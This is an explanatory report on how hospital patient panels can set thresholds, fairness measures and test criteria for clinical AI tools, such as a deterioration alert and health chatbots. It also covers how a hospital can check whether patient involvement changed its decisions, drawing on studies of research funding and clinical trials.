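Nobody has a good measure of whether a nurse looks at a patient. Staff could count the minutes nurses spend at each bed, but nurses can spend that time reading the screen. Staff could also survey patients about whether they felt noticed, but the sickest could not answer and others might be too grateful to complain. The panel therefore settles for a rule about conduct, and one confirmed breach brings the alert back for review. The rule deals with the worst cases, but it does not help a woman who sees the nurse glance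 at her score, concludes that she must be fine, and does not mention the pain in her chest. The panel should record that it has addressed only part of the member's worry.

No calculation produces a limit of exactly five percentage points or 15 minutes. Members can find a limit by going through possible results and saying at what point they would keep the alert switched off. They should do this before anyone sees the real results.

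Jaiswal and colleagues report that patients helped choose the measures of usability and acceptability for MARVIN, the Montréal chatbot for people with HIV. The team set pass marks in advance, and a version had to reach them before work moved to the next stage. In one test, 30 people used the chatbot for three weeks, and the team planned to revise and retest it if participants found it hard to use. Patients seldom have this much influence on what researchers measure. Jaiswal and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 10% of trials of AI-based digital health tools used participants' perspectives as an outcome.

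### Choosing between two thresholds

Whoever sets the alert's threshold also decides how many false alerts the hospital will accept to catch one more patient. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients will get worse. Setting A, the present threshold of 60, catches 40 of them and raises 95 false alerts. Setting B, a higher threshold, catches 30 and raises 38 false alerts.

Neither setting is better on both counts. To compare them, the data team can calculate the net benefit of each:

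net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n × w)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of patients caught, FP (false positives) is the number of false alerts, and n is the number of patients. The weight w is the harm of a false alert relative to the benefit of a caught case. If one caught case is worth nine false alerts, w is 1/9. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the calculation to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer has to convert both amounts to one currency before subtracting, and w likewise converts false alerts into units of caught patients.

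With w at 1/9, setting A has a net benefit of 0.040 − (0.095 × 1/9), or 0.0294. This is equivalent to catching about 29 patients in every 1,000 with no false alerts.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients caught | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 95 | 38 |
| Net benefit if one caught case is worth nine false alerts | **0.0294** | 0.0258 |
| Net benefit if one caught case is worth four false alerts | 0.0163 | **0.0205** |

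A is better if catching one more patient is worth nine false alerts, and B is better if it is worth four. They tie at about 5.7, because A catches ten more patients than B per 1,000 admissions but also gives 57 more false alerts. At 30,000 admissions a year, A would catch 300 more patients and give 1,710 more false alerts.

The hospital could also switch the alert off, or have nurses check every patient the way they check those who trigger it. Comparing each option with the next gives the range in which each is best.

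| If one caught case is worth | The best choice is |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.3 false alerts | No alert |
| 1.3 to 5.7 | Setting B |
| 5.7 to 85.5 | Setting A |
| More than 85.5 | Checking everyone |

A panel therefore has to agree only on a row of the table, not on an exact value of w. Vickers and colleagues similarly recommend the option with the highest net benefit across a range of reasonable preferences.

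### Why the data cannot supply w

With more records, the data team could be more certain of the 40 and the 95. By timing nurses, it could learn that a false alert takes 12 minutes. It still wouldn't know how many false alerts are worth accepting to catch one patient, because that depends on what people value.

A data team that never discusses w is likely to choose one by accident. A common method picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that this treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. On the invented ward, 950 patients stay well and 50 get worse, so one percentage point of specificity is 9.5 false alerts and one point of sensitivity is half a patient. Under this method, catching one more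 patient therefore counts as much as avoiding 19 false alerts. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* criticizes AUC for also having a built-in weighting of errors. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC as a measure of ranking, but agree that no AUC, however high, shows that a tool is useful.

Clinicians also disagree about w. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Clinicians from different countries suggested risk thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues note that patients' preferences may also affect the weights, but describe setting the range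 with medical experts.

Patients have a claim to help set w because both kinds of error affect them. When the tool misses a problem, a patient's blood pressure can fall without anyone noticing. When it raises a false alert, another patient can be left waiting for help to the toilet while the nurse responds. Nurses have a claim too, because they answer the alerts and are better placed than patients to know how many false ones it takes before they stop hurrying.

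That last point is also a weakness of the formula, which assigns every false alert the same harm even though the tenth in a shift may do more harm than the first. It also counts a patient as caught whether or not treatment helps. Vickers and colleagues explain that the more effective the treatment, the more false positives it is reasonable to accept. Members should therefore hear how often an early response changes the outcome before they decide what a caught case is worth.

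### Asking people what a false alert is worth

Researchers have measured such preferences in cancer screening, and their evidence is stronger than any from an AI panel so far. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered 75 patients and 50 professionals a series of choices between two scans for bowel cancer. The enhanced scan would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened but would also raise more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers increased the number of false alarms with each question to find where each person would stop preferring the enhanced scan.

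The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms for one extra cancer found. The median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer, so the patients' true median may be higher. Participants had learned that about one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found.

Some of the patients may not have understood the numbers. Of the 72 whose answers Boone and colleagues analysed, the 27 who would not trade at all were older, poorer and less educated than the rest. When the software reminded participants of the harms, about a third of those who had refused to trade changed their minds. But an interviewer had taken each patient through the choices, and the researchers had already excluded three people who could not follow the task. It is also reasonable to fear a missed cancer more than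 a colonoscopy. For polyps, which are much less dangerous, the same patients accepted a median of only 22 extra false alarms.

These figures do not apply to a ward alert, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time rather than sending a patient for a colonoscopy. Boone and colleagues also excluded anyone with a history of bowel cancer, so their patients were people who might need the scan but had no lived experience of the disease. Panels can still use the method, though. A facilitator could tell members that setting A would catch ten more patients than setting B but raise 57 more false alerts, each of which would take a nurse away from another patient for 12 minutes. If a member thinks A is worthwhile, the facilitator raises the number of false alerts until she changes her mind, and if she doesn't, the facilitator lowers it. Members should imagine not knowing whether they will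 be the patient who gets worse or the one in the next bed.

Another approach is to ask how high a patient's risk should be before the software calls a nurse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 10% would imply that he considers it nine times as bad. Most people find a question about risk quicker to answer, but harder to connect with events on a ward. If a member's answers to the two kinds of question do not match, the facilitator should show her both and let her decide which is closer to her view.

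### When members disagree

Suppose the twelve panel members give these answers when asked how many false alerts they would accept to catch one patient: 2, 3, 4, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20, and "any number". The last answer makes it impossible to calculate a mean. The median is 8.5, which favours setting A, as do seven of the twelve members. The member who answered "any number" would also choose A over B, but would rather have nurses check everyone.

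Before it votes, the panel should find out why the four who favour B gave low numbers. One of them may believe that a false alert keeps a nurse away for half an hour, which the data team can check. Another may doubt that nurses can do much for a patient once the alert goes off, which the clinicians can address. Some of the disagreement may disappear once everyone has the same facts. The rest is a difference in values, and the report should show it, because a single agreed figure of 8.5 would hide that a third of the panel wanted the other setting.

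The hospital may also be able to make the choice easier by reducing the harm from each false alert. For example, a healthcare assistant could check on the patient first and call the nurse only if something seemed wrong. A member who had been willing to accept four false alerts for each patient caught might then accept eight.

Nurses should answer the same questions, and the hospital should report their answers separately, because pooling 12 patients with 60 nurses would mostly show what nurses think. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* (2026) describes a proposal by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues that also keeps groups separate, for AI that gives advice and so has no single threshold to adjust. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would each say what they would do in a large set of difficult cases. Testers would then give the AI the same cases and publish a label showing which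 group's majority it most resembled. In one case, a young woman with anorexia refused food supplements in hospital. Asked about feeding her by tube against her will, 47% of clinicians put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. The answers of 14 language models were also split, so a hospital that bought any one of them would be taking a side, probably without knowing which.

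### Fairness measures can conflict

The requirement about interpreters compares sensitivity between groups. This fits the definition of fairness in *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which is that a model should be about as likely to correctly prioritise one person as another with comparable clinical need. But a member might want an alert to mean the same thing for everyone, so that nurses take it equally seriously at every bed. That requires equal predictive value, which the hospital may be unable to achieve alongside equal sensitivity.

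Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients aged 75 or over get worse, compared with 50 of every 1,000 younger ones.

| | 75 and over, threshold 60 | Under 75, threshold 60 | Under 75, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who get worse, per 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Patients caught | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 90 | 95 | 38 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Predictive value | 47% | 30% | 44% |

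With one threshold for everybody, the alert catches 80% of the patients who get worse in each age group, but an alert is much more likely to be false for a younger patient. The hospital can bring the predictive values close together by raising the threshold for younger patients. The alert then misses 40% of the younger patients who get worse, twice the share it misses among older patients.

The vendor cannot fix this by being more careful. Predictive value depends on how common the event is, so if one group gets worse more often than another, no tool that raises false alerts can have the same sensitivity, specificity and predictive value for both. Other measures, such as demographic parity, add more conflicts. Demographic parity would require the software to alert for the same share of each group, but at a threshold of 60 it alerts for 17% of older patients and 13.5% of younger ones. That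 difference is hardly unfair, since the older patients are sicker.

The panel can choose a measure based on the harm members want to avoid. If they mainly fear that the alert will miss people, they should ask for equal sensitivity. If an alert leads to something unpleasant, such as a move to another ward in the middle of the night, they might care more about predictive value.

Sometimes people disagree about whether there is any unfairness to measure. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after the bank allows for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on these because of discrimination. Some people will call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, and others biased because it adds to an existing injustice. A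 hospital would face the same argument over software that accurately predicted a low chance of recovery for people who had been unable to see a doctor earlier.

Researchers sometimes choose a fairness measure on patients' behalf. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses American health survey data to show how health care providers, public health officials and patient advocacy groups might reach a compromise. The researchers assigned each group a measure they thought would suit it, so the paper shows how a negotiation could work but not what patients want.

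When researchers ask people how to measure fairness, they may choose differently from experts. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of credit ratings, people without AI expertise most often chose counterfactual fairness, which asks whether the decision about a person would have been the same had they belonged to another group. They picked it 31 times, a definition of their own 28 times and equal opportunity, which compares sensitivity between groups, 20 times. According to the study, AI experts often prefer group measures such as demographic parity because these are easier to apply. A patient who asks "Would it have caught me if I were white?" is asking about counterfactual fairness. Her question is hard to test because the data team has to guess what else in her records would have been different.

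In *Engaging an advisory board in discussions about the ethical relevance*, Brandt, Au and colleagues (2025) discussed algorithmic bias and fairness with an advisory board, which is closer to what a hospital panel would do. A facilitator could show panel members the table above without the technical names and ask which version they would rather defend to the family of a patient whom the alert had missed.

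### Who is in the data

No one can compare groups that the records do not identify. STANDING Together, an international initiative with British public funding, spent two years developing recommendations on health AI datasets with input from people in 58 countries. It recommends that those who compile or use a dataset be open about who is in it, who is missing, and how they made the important decisions. A panel can apply this without statistics by requiring the vendor to state in writing how many patients in its data needed an interpreter, or to say that it does not know. If the vendor refused, the hospital would count the requirement as failed.

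*Exploring patient and public participation in the STANDING Together initiative* (Gath, Leung and colleagues, 2024) describes the work of fifteen public members, some new to public involvement and one a co-author of Britain's national standards for it. Public members joined the steering group, helped write the funding application and study protocols, and co-authored the publications. "We weren't here just for decoration", one of them said. Gath, Leung and colleagues single out the public members' part in designing the process by which participants reached agreement.

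Helping to design how a group reaches agreement is a much bigger role than commenting on a draft, because it can influence every recommendation, even if nobody can trace a particular sentence to the people who helped. However, Gath and colleagues do not name a recommendation that the public members added, removed or reworded. They say that the research team recognised an improvement in quality and trustworthiness, but they wrote the account with that team. One member also warned that, because the training offered extra help to people who identified gaps in their own knowledge, public members might have to work out for themselves what they did not know.

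### A chatbot test with questions from Indian communities

A chatbot has no threshold, and the questions people ask it may have no single right answer. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* describes Samiksha, a test that three organisations, including Microsoft Research India, developed in India in 2025. The researchers first interviewed five civil society organisations that work on health, four of which had already launched chatbots. They drew eight themes from the interviews, such as maternal health and care for older relatives.

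Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in their native languages, Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One was about the risks of a normal delivery six years after a Caesarean, and another was about what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The researchers also had workers adapt 780 questions from real chatbot logs, but left these out of the test because many made little sense outside the original conversation. Leaving them out was a loss, since the questions that workers made up tended to be less urgent than those people ask when something is wrong.

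Three language models answered the 810 questions. Twenty-three data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged whether each answer was clear, helpful, seemingly accurate, and complete without being wordy. They also compared answers in pairs and recorded a voice note to explain each choice. Two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, also judged the answers. Sarvam-M was one of the three models under test, so the researchers could check whether it favoured its own answers.

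The AI judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, while people gave lower and more varied ones. The AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People and AI judges all ranked Llama-3.1 last, but people preferred Qwen3 overall and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. According to the researchers, people penalised missing information, subtle errors and awkward language that the AI judges tended to overlook.

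All these models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the warning about using AI in place of human judges. But when a judge gives almost every answer top marks, the scores vary so little that a low correlation does not mean the judge is wrong each time. The data workers were not clinicians and reported that accuracy was hard to assess. Their scores show whether an answer seemed trustworthy to people like them, so a hospital would still need a doctor to check whether it was safe.

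The word "communities" also overstates how broad a group took part. The data workers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. The organisations knew poorer and more rural patients, but received no payment and had time for only a few hours of interviews. The examples that the researchers gave the workers influenced the questions they wrote, with one about snakebite leading to several questions about rat bites. A hospital that asks its panel to write test questions should collect some before it shows members any examples.

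### What a score leaves out

The most serious objection to measurable criteria is that they lose what made the testimony valuable. Samiksha provides good evidence for this. The civil society organisations wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, to reassure people without giving them orders, and to remember that many patients make decisions with their families. The researchers reduced this advice to the four questions about clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, partly because the test allowed the chatbot only one reply to each question it was asked. A chatbot that replied by asking "How long have you had the pain?" would have followed the organisations' advice but probably lost marks for being incomplete.

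The researchers wrote example questions to guide the data workers. One is from an imagined patient who cannot speak freely to her gynaecologist because the doctor tells her mother everything. She wants to change doctors without making it awkward. An answer explaining how to register with another clinic could earn full marks on all four criteria but be useless to her if her mother drives her to appointments.

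Staff can also meet a limit without preventing the harm. If the hospital requires a nurse to arrive within 15 minutes, a busy nurse may silence the alert from the doorway and return to another patient. Recorded response times would improve, but the man in the bed would be no better off.

If nobody measures the problem a panel member describes, the report often omits it or reduces it to "some concerns about fairness". A vendor can respond to a moving story with sympathy and marketing material, but it is much harder to respond that way to a measured gap of 25 percentage points. A pass/fail limit also still applies when the member who asked for it is too ill to come to the meeting.

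The panel can keep the testimony as well as the number. In Samiksha, voice notes recorded why a person had marked an answer down, which four scores could not convey. A hospital could print each member's own words beside the requirement that came from them. Before the panel adopts the requirement, someone should ask the member whether a tool could pass it and still do what she feared. She is likely to think of the nurse in the doorway sooner than the data team would. The panel could then add a monthly check of a few alerts, in which someone asks the patient what happened.

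Some remarks should not become criteria. A member who says the ward needs another nurse more than it needs an alert is questioning whether to buy the tool. If staff turn her remark into a limit on response times, they will appear to have listened while leaving that question unanswered. They should send the remark to the committee in her own words, with the cost of another nurse.

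## Checking whether involvement changed the result

A panel can adopt requirements that came from patients and still not know whether the hospital would have set the same ones without them. Patients on a panel could make a difference by raising issues that the other members miss, changing what the hospital decides, improving outcomes for later patients, or increasing people's trust in the hospital's AI.

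None of these effects guarantees another. A panel member may point out that the deterioration alert misses patients who need an interpreter, and the hospital may ignore her. Even if the hospital delays the launch because of her comment, patients may be no healthier. People may also trust the alert because patients reviewed it, even if the review changed nothing.

Controlled or before-and-after studies of patients on AI review panels are hard to find, even in research from 2025 and 2026. The evidence on patient involvement is stronger in research funding and clinical trials, but only some of it applies to a hospital panel.

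### Different issues

AI-Multiply, the British project on long-term conditions, offers some of the best evidence that patients raise different issues about AI than researchers do. Thompson and colleagues drew on a log that staff kept during the project. Patients and researchers disagreed about which outcomes to predict and which records to use. Patients wanted the team to link records from pharmacies, dentists and specialists, while the researchers concentrated on the records they could get.

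The log is a more reliable record of who said what than later memory, although the staff who ran the involvement wrote most of it. It has less information about what happened next. A junior researcher said that the patients had prompted new thinking about how to implement machine learning tools, but did not name a specific change.

Patients can also change a discussion by asking what something means. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners* is based on 20 interviews about the two patients on the Montréal hospital's steering committee. All the directors said the patients' presence had not changed the nature of the discussions. But 14 interviewees said the patients' questions about jargon and acronyms had helped everyone understand, including directors who had not liked to ask. One of the patients also asked why the hospital didn't have more AI projects, so a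 hospital should not assume that patients will always urge caution.

### Different decisions

Research funders have studied patients' influence on decisions most closely, because their reviewers score each proposal. In 1995 the US Army's breast cancer research programme began including breast cancer survivors, whom it called consumers, as voting members of its scientific panels. According to CDMRP's *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels*, a poster from the programme itself, each survivor needed a nomination from a breast cancer group.

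Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues (2002), in *Quantitative Impact of Including Consumers in the Scientific Review*, analysed the scores that 85 consumers and 638 scientists gave to 2,190 proposals on a scale from 1.0 (outstanding) to 5.0 (acceptable). When they recalculated each final score without the consumers' votes, it stayed the same for 76.2% of proposals. The consumers' votes had made the score more favourable for 15.2% and less favourable for 8.6%, and all but 13 of these changes were 0.1.

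These differences are small partly because each panel had few consumers. The 42 panels averaged about 15 scientists and two consumers each. To move the average score by 0.1, the two consumers would have had to score a proposal about 0.85 points differently from the scientists, on a scale that spans only four points. The recalculation also removes the consumers' votes but not their arguments. If a survivor convinced the scientists that few women would agree to a gruelling treatment, the scientists would have changed their own scores, and her influence would not show up in the comparison.

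Andejeski, Breslau and colleagues (2002) report in *Benefits and Drawbacks of Including Consumer Reviewers in the Scientific Merit Review* that scientists feared consumers would affect the scoring, while consumers feared that scientists would not take them seriously. If a hospital gives two patients a vote on a large committee, counting votes will probably show very little effect, whether or not the patients influenced anyone.

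The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) reported a much larger change. In its first funding round, in 2012, scientists scored 480 applications, and a mixed group of scientists, patients and other stakeholders then reviewed the best of them. Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues found that only 13 of the 25 applications with the best final scores had been in the scientists' top 25 (*Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review*, 2014).

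*Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes several differences between the two phases besides the addition of patients, so patients may not account for the other 12. In the second phase, two scientists who had not taken part in the first scored each application alongside one patient and one other stakeholder, such as a nurse. The patients and stakeholders based their scores on three of PCORI's eight criteria. A panel of 21 then discussed the leading applications in person. The new scientists, the different criteria and the discussion could each have changed the ranking.

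Another study in the same review shows how much rankings can change even when no patients take part. At a Canadian university medical centre, 11 experienced researchers ranked 32 proposals that pairs of reviewers had also scored in the usual way. The two methods agreed poorly on which proposals to fund, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital's decisions might also change if it added four more data scientists to its committee.

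PCORI's later review rounds do not settle whether involvement changed the result. *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues) analysed 1,312 applications from 2013 to 2015, with 139 patients among the 535 reviewers. Before discussion, patients were more lenient than scientists, with average scores of 4.2 and 4.9 respectively on a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). In 2012, however, patients and stakeholders had appeared to be more critical. Scientists' ratings of technical merit had the strongest association with every group's final scores.

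The published version, *Unique Review Criteria and Patient and Stakeholder Reviewers* (2018), adds that applications were more likely to get funding if patients had given them high ratings for their potential to improve care. But patients and scientists may have liked the same applications, in which case PCORI would have funded many of them anyway. PCORI's own staff and governors designed and ran the analysis.

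In a scheme at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, experts reviewed research proposals first, and a committee trained to represent the community's view then reviewed them again. This order makes it easier to trace which decisions changed. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, nine projects received funding that the usual method would not have selected. A second committee of experts might also have chosen different projects, so this does not prove that the community's knowledge made the difference. A hospital could easily use the same order by having its technical committee write down a provisional decision on a tool before seeing the patients' report. Anyone could then compare that decision with the final one.

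The Montréal hospital is the closest in setting to an AI panel, but the evidence from it is the weakest. During budget cuts, one patient asked whether the directors were assessing how each measure would affect patients, and the committee began to grade savings by the risk to patients. This is a real change, and AI reviewers could use the same idea. However, the researchers could not attend meetings or read the committee's documents, and nobody had systematically tracked its decisions. Several of the researchers had also helped introduce the patient partners.

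Stanford's claims about its own panel have a similar gap. Stanford says which subjects patients influenced decisions on, but not what the hospital would have done without their input.

### Better results for patients

The strongest evidence on results is about how many people join clinical trials, not about their health. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, combined seven randomised studies that compared recruitment with and without some form of involvement. In most, patients or other lay people helped write or present information about a trial.

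Involvement raised the odds of joining a trial by 16% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 100 of every 1,000 people invited would normally join, about 14 more would join with involvement, with a plausible range of one to 30 more. Some of the increase may have come from professional designers and other experts, because only one of the randomised interventions used involvement alone. The results on whether participants stayed in trials were inconclusive.

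Crocker and colleagues also compared involvement with and without lived experience, which matters more for choosing panel members. The odds ratio was 3.14 when at least one person involved had experience of the condition as a patient or carer, and 1.07 when nobody did. In the same group of 1,000, about 259 people would join in the first case and 106 in the second.

Such a large difference needs better evidence than this comparison provides. For the comparison, Crocker and colleagues added 12 non-randomized studies, all at serious or critical risk of bias. They assumed there had been no lived experience if a paper did not mention it and its authors did not reply to questions. Lived experience was one of 11 study characteristics they examined, and the only one that made a significant difference (P = 0.02). If none of the 11 made a real difference and the tests were independent, there would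 still be about a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. Crocker and colleagues call the finding exploratory and advise caution.

Two of the added studies show that the success of recruiting through churches depends on local circumstances. In Arizona, Catholic church partners suggested recruiting Mexican Americans at high risk of diabetes through talks on healthy living, and this worked far better than the researchers' own methods (odds ratio 13.48). In Michigan, churches and other religious organisations recruited African Americans with diabetes less successfully than the health system did (odds ratio 0.41). The Michigan researchers suggested that people may not have wanted others in their congregation to know about their illness. A hospital that asks a church to find panel members could have the same problem.

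The randomised results are most relevant when a panel comments on what a hospital tells patients. If patients can make a trial leaflet clearer, they can probably do the same for a notice about an AI scribe. But the results do not show that patients can recognise an unsafe alert, and none of the studies tested the effect of involving patients in choosing a trial's question or design. Higher enrolment also isn't always good for the person who enrols. A hospital that persuaded more patients to let software record their appointments would have a more successful launch, but it would not necessarily provide better care.

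### More trust

People who have served on mixed panels usually approve of them. After the Army's 1995 panels, 83.9% of scientists and 98.2% of consumers said that including consumers was beneficial. In the programme's surveys from 1995 to 1997, both groups were more supportive after taking part than before. Only about 61% to 67% of participants completed both questionnaires each year, and CDMRP acknowledges that participants may have behaved differently because they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

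These surveys measure the trust of people in the room. A hospital is more likely to want the trust of patients who will never meet the panel, and it could test whether telling them about the panel affects that trust. *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment* (Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues, 2016) used a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole groups instead of individuals, to study whether advertising patients' involvement affects recruitment. Similarly, a hospital could mention its patient panel in the notices about the AI scribe at half its clinics, chosen at random, and ask patients at all of them how much they trust the software.

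If trust were higher at clinics where the notice mentioned the panel, that would show only that the sentence was persuasive. Every clinic would be using the same software, so the comparison could not show whether the panel had made the scribe more trustworthy. Involvement can lend legitimacy to a decision it did not affect, so the hospital should also state in the notice what the panel changed.

### Four records to keep

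A hospital can collect much better evidence about its own panel without running a formal study.

1. **Private scores.** Before the discussion, each member writes down a score from 1 to 5 for whether the hospital should use the tool, with their concerns. They score it again afterwards and explain any change in a sentence.
2. **An issue log.** A member of staff records each issue, who raised it, and whether it came from a private note or first arose in the discussion.
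3. **A written reply.** Whoever decides about the tool accepts, amends or rejects each recommendation and gives a reason.
4. **A check after a year.** Someone who was not part of the review finds out whether the hospital kept its promises and what happened as a result.

The explanations matter because discussion changes people's minds even when no patients are present. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which discussion changed the funding decision for 10–13% of research proposals. If a data scientist's score for the alert falls from 4 to 2, the hospital needs to know whether a patient's story or a colleague's point about missing data changed her mind.

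AI-Multiply's log is a useful model. Before each session, researchers stated what they wanted from it, and afterwards the involvement team asked them what they had done with the answers. The team had simplified a more elaborate planning framework because researchers had little time and found it a burden. A hospital's log can be as short as this invented example for the deterioration alert.

| Issue | Who raised it | Hospital's reply | After a year |
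|---|---|---|---|
| The alert misses more patients who need an interpreter | A patient member, in a private note | Accepted: nurses make extra checks on these patients | Three of five wards make the checks at night |
| Blood tests at four in the morning wake people who are well | A patient member, during discussion | Amended: only patients whose score is rising have the test | Fewer tests, but no fewer complaints about sleep |
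| The vendor may change the software without warning | A data scientist and a patient member, in private notes | Accepted: each new version goes through a silent trial | One update, which the hospital tested first |

Checking whether patients' health improved is much harder. In the invented test, 100 of the 10,000 admissions were patients who needed an interpreter and got worse, so a hospital with 30,000 admissions a year would have about 300. Suppose it introduces the extra checks on half its wards, chosen at random, and a year later finds 130 such cases there and 150 on the other wards. That difference could easily be due to chance. The hospital should still publish the figures, because several hospitals together might have enough cases to show whether the checks helped.

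### A log of 40 issues

Suppose the complete log for the alert contains 40 issues. Technical members alone raised 20, patient members alone raised 14, and both groups raised the other six. Of the 14 that only patient members raised, six led to changes in the conditions under which the hospital will use the alert.

Patients were therefore the only source of 14 of the 40 issues (35%), and six of those 14 (15% of all issues) changed the conditions of use. These figures would justify looking closely at what the patients said, but they are easy to over-interpret.

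The counts depend on how staff divide up the issues. If six of the patients' 14 issues describe different ways the alert disturbs people at night, another member of staff might record them as one. Patients would then be the only source of nine issues out of 35, or 26%, even though nobody had said anything different. Two people should therefore sort the issues separately, without knowing who raised them, and compare their lists.

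The shares also give every issue the same weight, so a confusing word in a leaflet counts as much as a fault that could kill someone. The hospital can't tell from the 15% whether the new conditions made patients safer, or whether a clinician would have asked for the same ones the following week. A technical member who hears a patient raise an issue has no reason to repeat it, so some issues may seem to have been noticed only by patients just because a patient spoke first. Private notes reduce this problem because everyone writes them before anyone speaks.

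A low share would be just as hard to interpret. If only one of the patients' 14 issues had changed anything, the other 13 might have been unimportant, or the hospital might have been unwilling to listen. The written replies would help an outsider judge which was more likely.

### Reporting what patients did and did not change

GRIPP2, a checklist published in 2017, helps researchers report patient and public involvement consistently. Its short form has five items: the aim of the involvement, its methods, its results, how much it influenced the study, and what went well or badly. A longer form is for studies whose main subject is involvement.

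*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a 2026 randomised trial about explaining AI to surgical patients, used GRIPP2 to document patient and public involvement. Three advisers with lived experience helped remove technical and promotional wording from the patients' materials and strengthen the messages about human oversight. A public group later influenced how the researchers interpreted their findings. According to the paper, public contributors had no authority over the trial's design, recruitment or analysis, and did not change its planned outcomes.

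Hospitals most often leave out this last kind of statement. A hospital could publish the same five items after every review, with a list of the recommendations it rejected. The checklist makes it harder to describe a few comments on a leaflet as shared decision-making, though it does not make involvement more effective.

### The missing comparison

Even with a perfect log, the hospital cannot separate the benefit of the four patient members' lived experience from the benefit of having four more reviewers. Anyone reading about the alert for the first time might notice that nobody has said what happens at night. To find out what lived experience adds, the hospital needs a comparison group of lay people with the same training, pay, papers and time, but without the relevant experience.

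For the alert, the comparison group could be people who have not spent a night in hospital for ten years or sat with a relative who was getting worse. The hospital should match them to the patient members as closely as it can in age and education. The patients, the comparison group and the technical members would review the alert separately and list their concerns. Staff would combine the lists and remove the names, and independent judges would decide which concerns were real and how much harm each could cause.

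Suppose the comparison group also finds nine of the 14 issues that only patients had raised. New reviewers were evidently enough to find those nine, so lived experience may explain only the other five. If the comparison group finds none of the 14, the case for lived experience is much stronger. The comparison group may also find faults that the patients missed, which would be a reason to have more lay reviewers of any kind.

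One tool would not be enough, because all five issues could come from a single observant member. The groups would need to review perhaps a dozen tools, preferably at several hospitals. Some could be old tools whose faults are already known, as long as no reviewer has heard of them. The researchers could then count how many of the known faults each group found, instead of relying only on judges' opinions.

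Researchers can randomly assign training but not illness, so people with and without experience of a condition may still differ in other ways, such as how much they trust doctors. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) describes an experiment that grouped people by whether they, or someone they lived with, had a particular health condition. Half of each group, chosen at random, learned how to recognise AI-generated text, while the other half only practised the task. Everyone then judged whether replies to health questions came from a physician or from ChatGPT. Reviewing a hospital tool requires different skills, but researchers could use the same four groups to study the effects of experience and training separately.

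Research on health AI rarely includes people chosen for their experience of a condition, let alone a comparison group. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), which covers tests of software that explains its own output, found only three studies of how people with experience of a specific condition used the explanations.

Cost is not the main obstacle. Four comparison members, at the pay and hours in the panel's yearly budget, would cost £5,500 a year, plus the time of a facilitator and the judges. Hospitals could share the work by each paying for a few reviews and combining the results.
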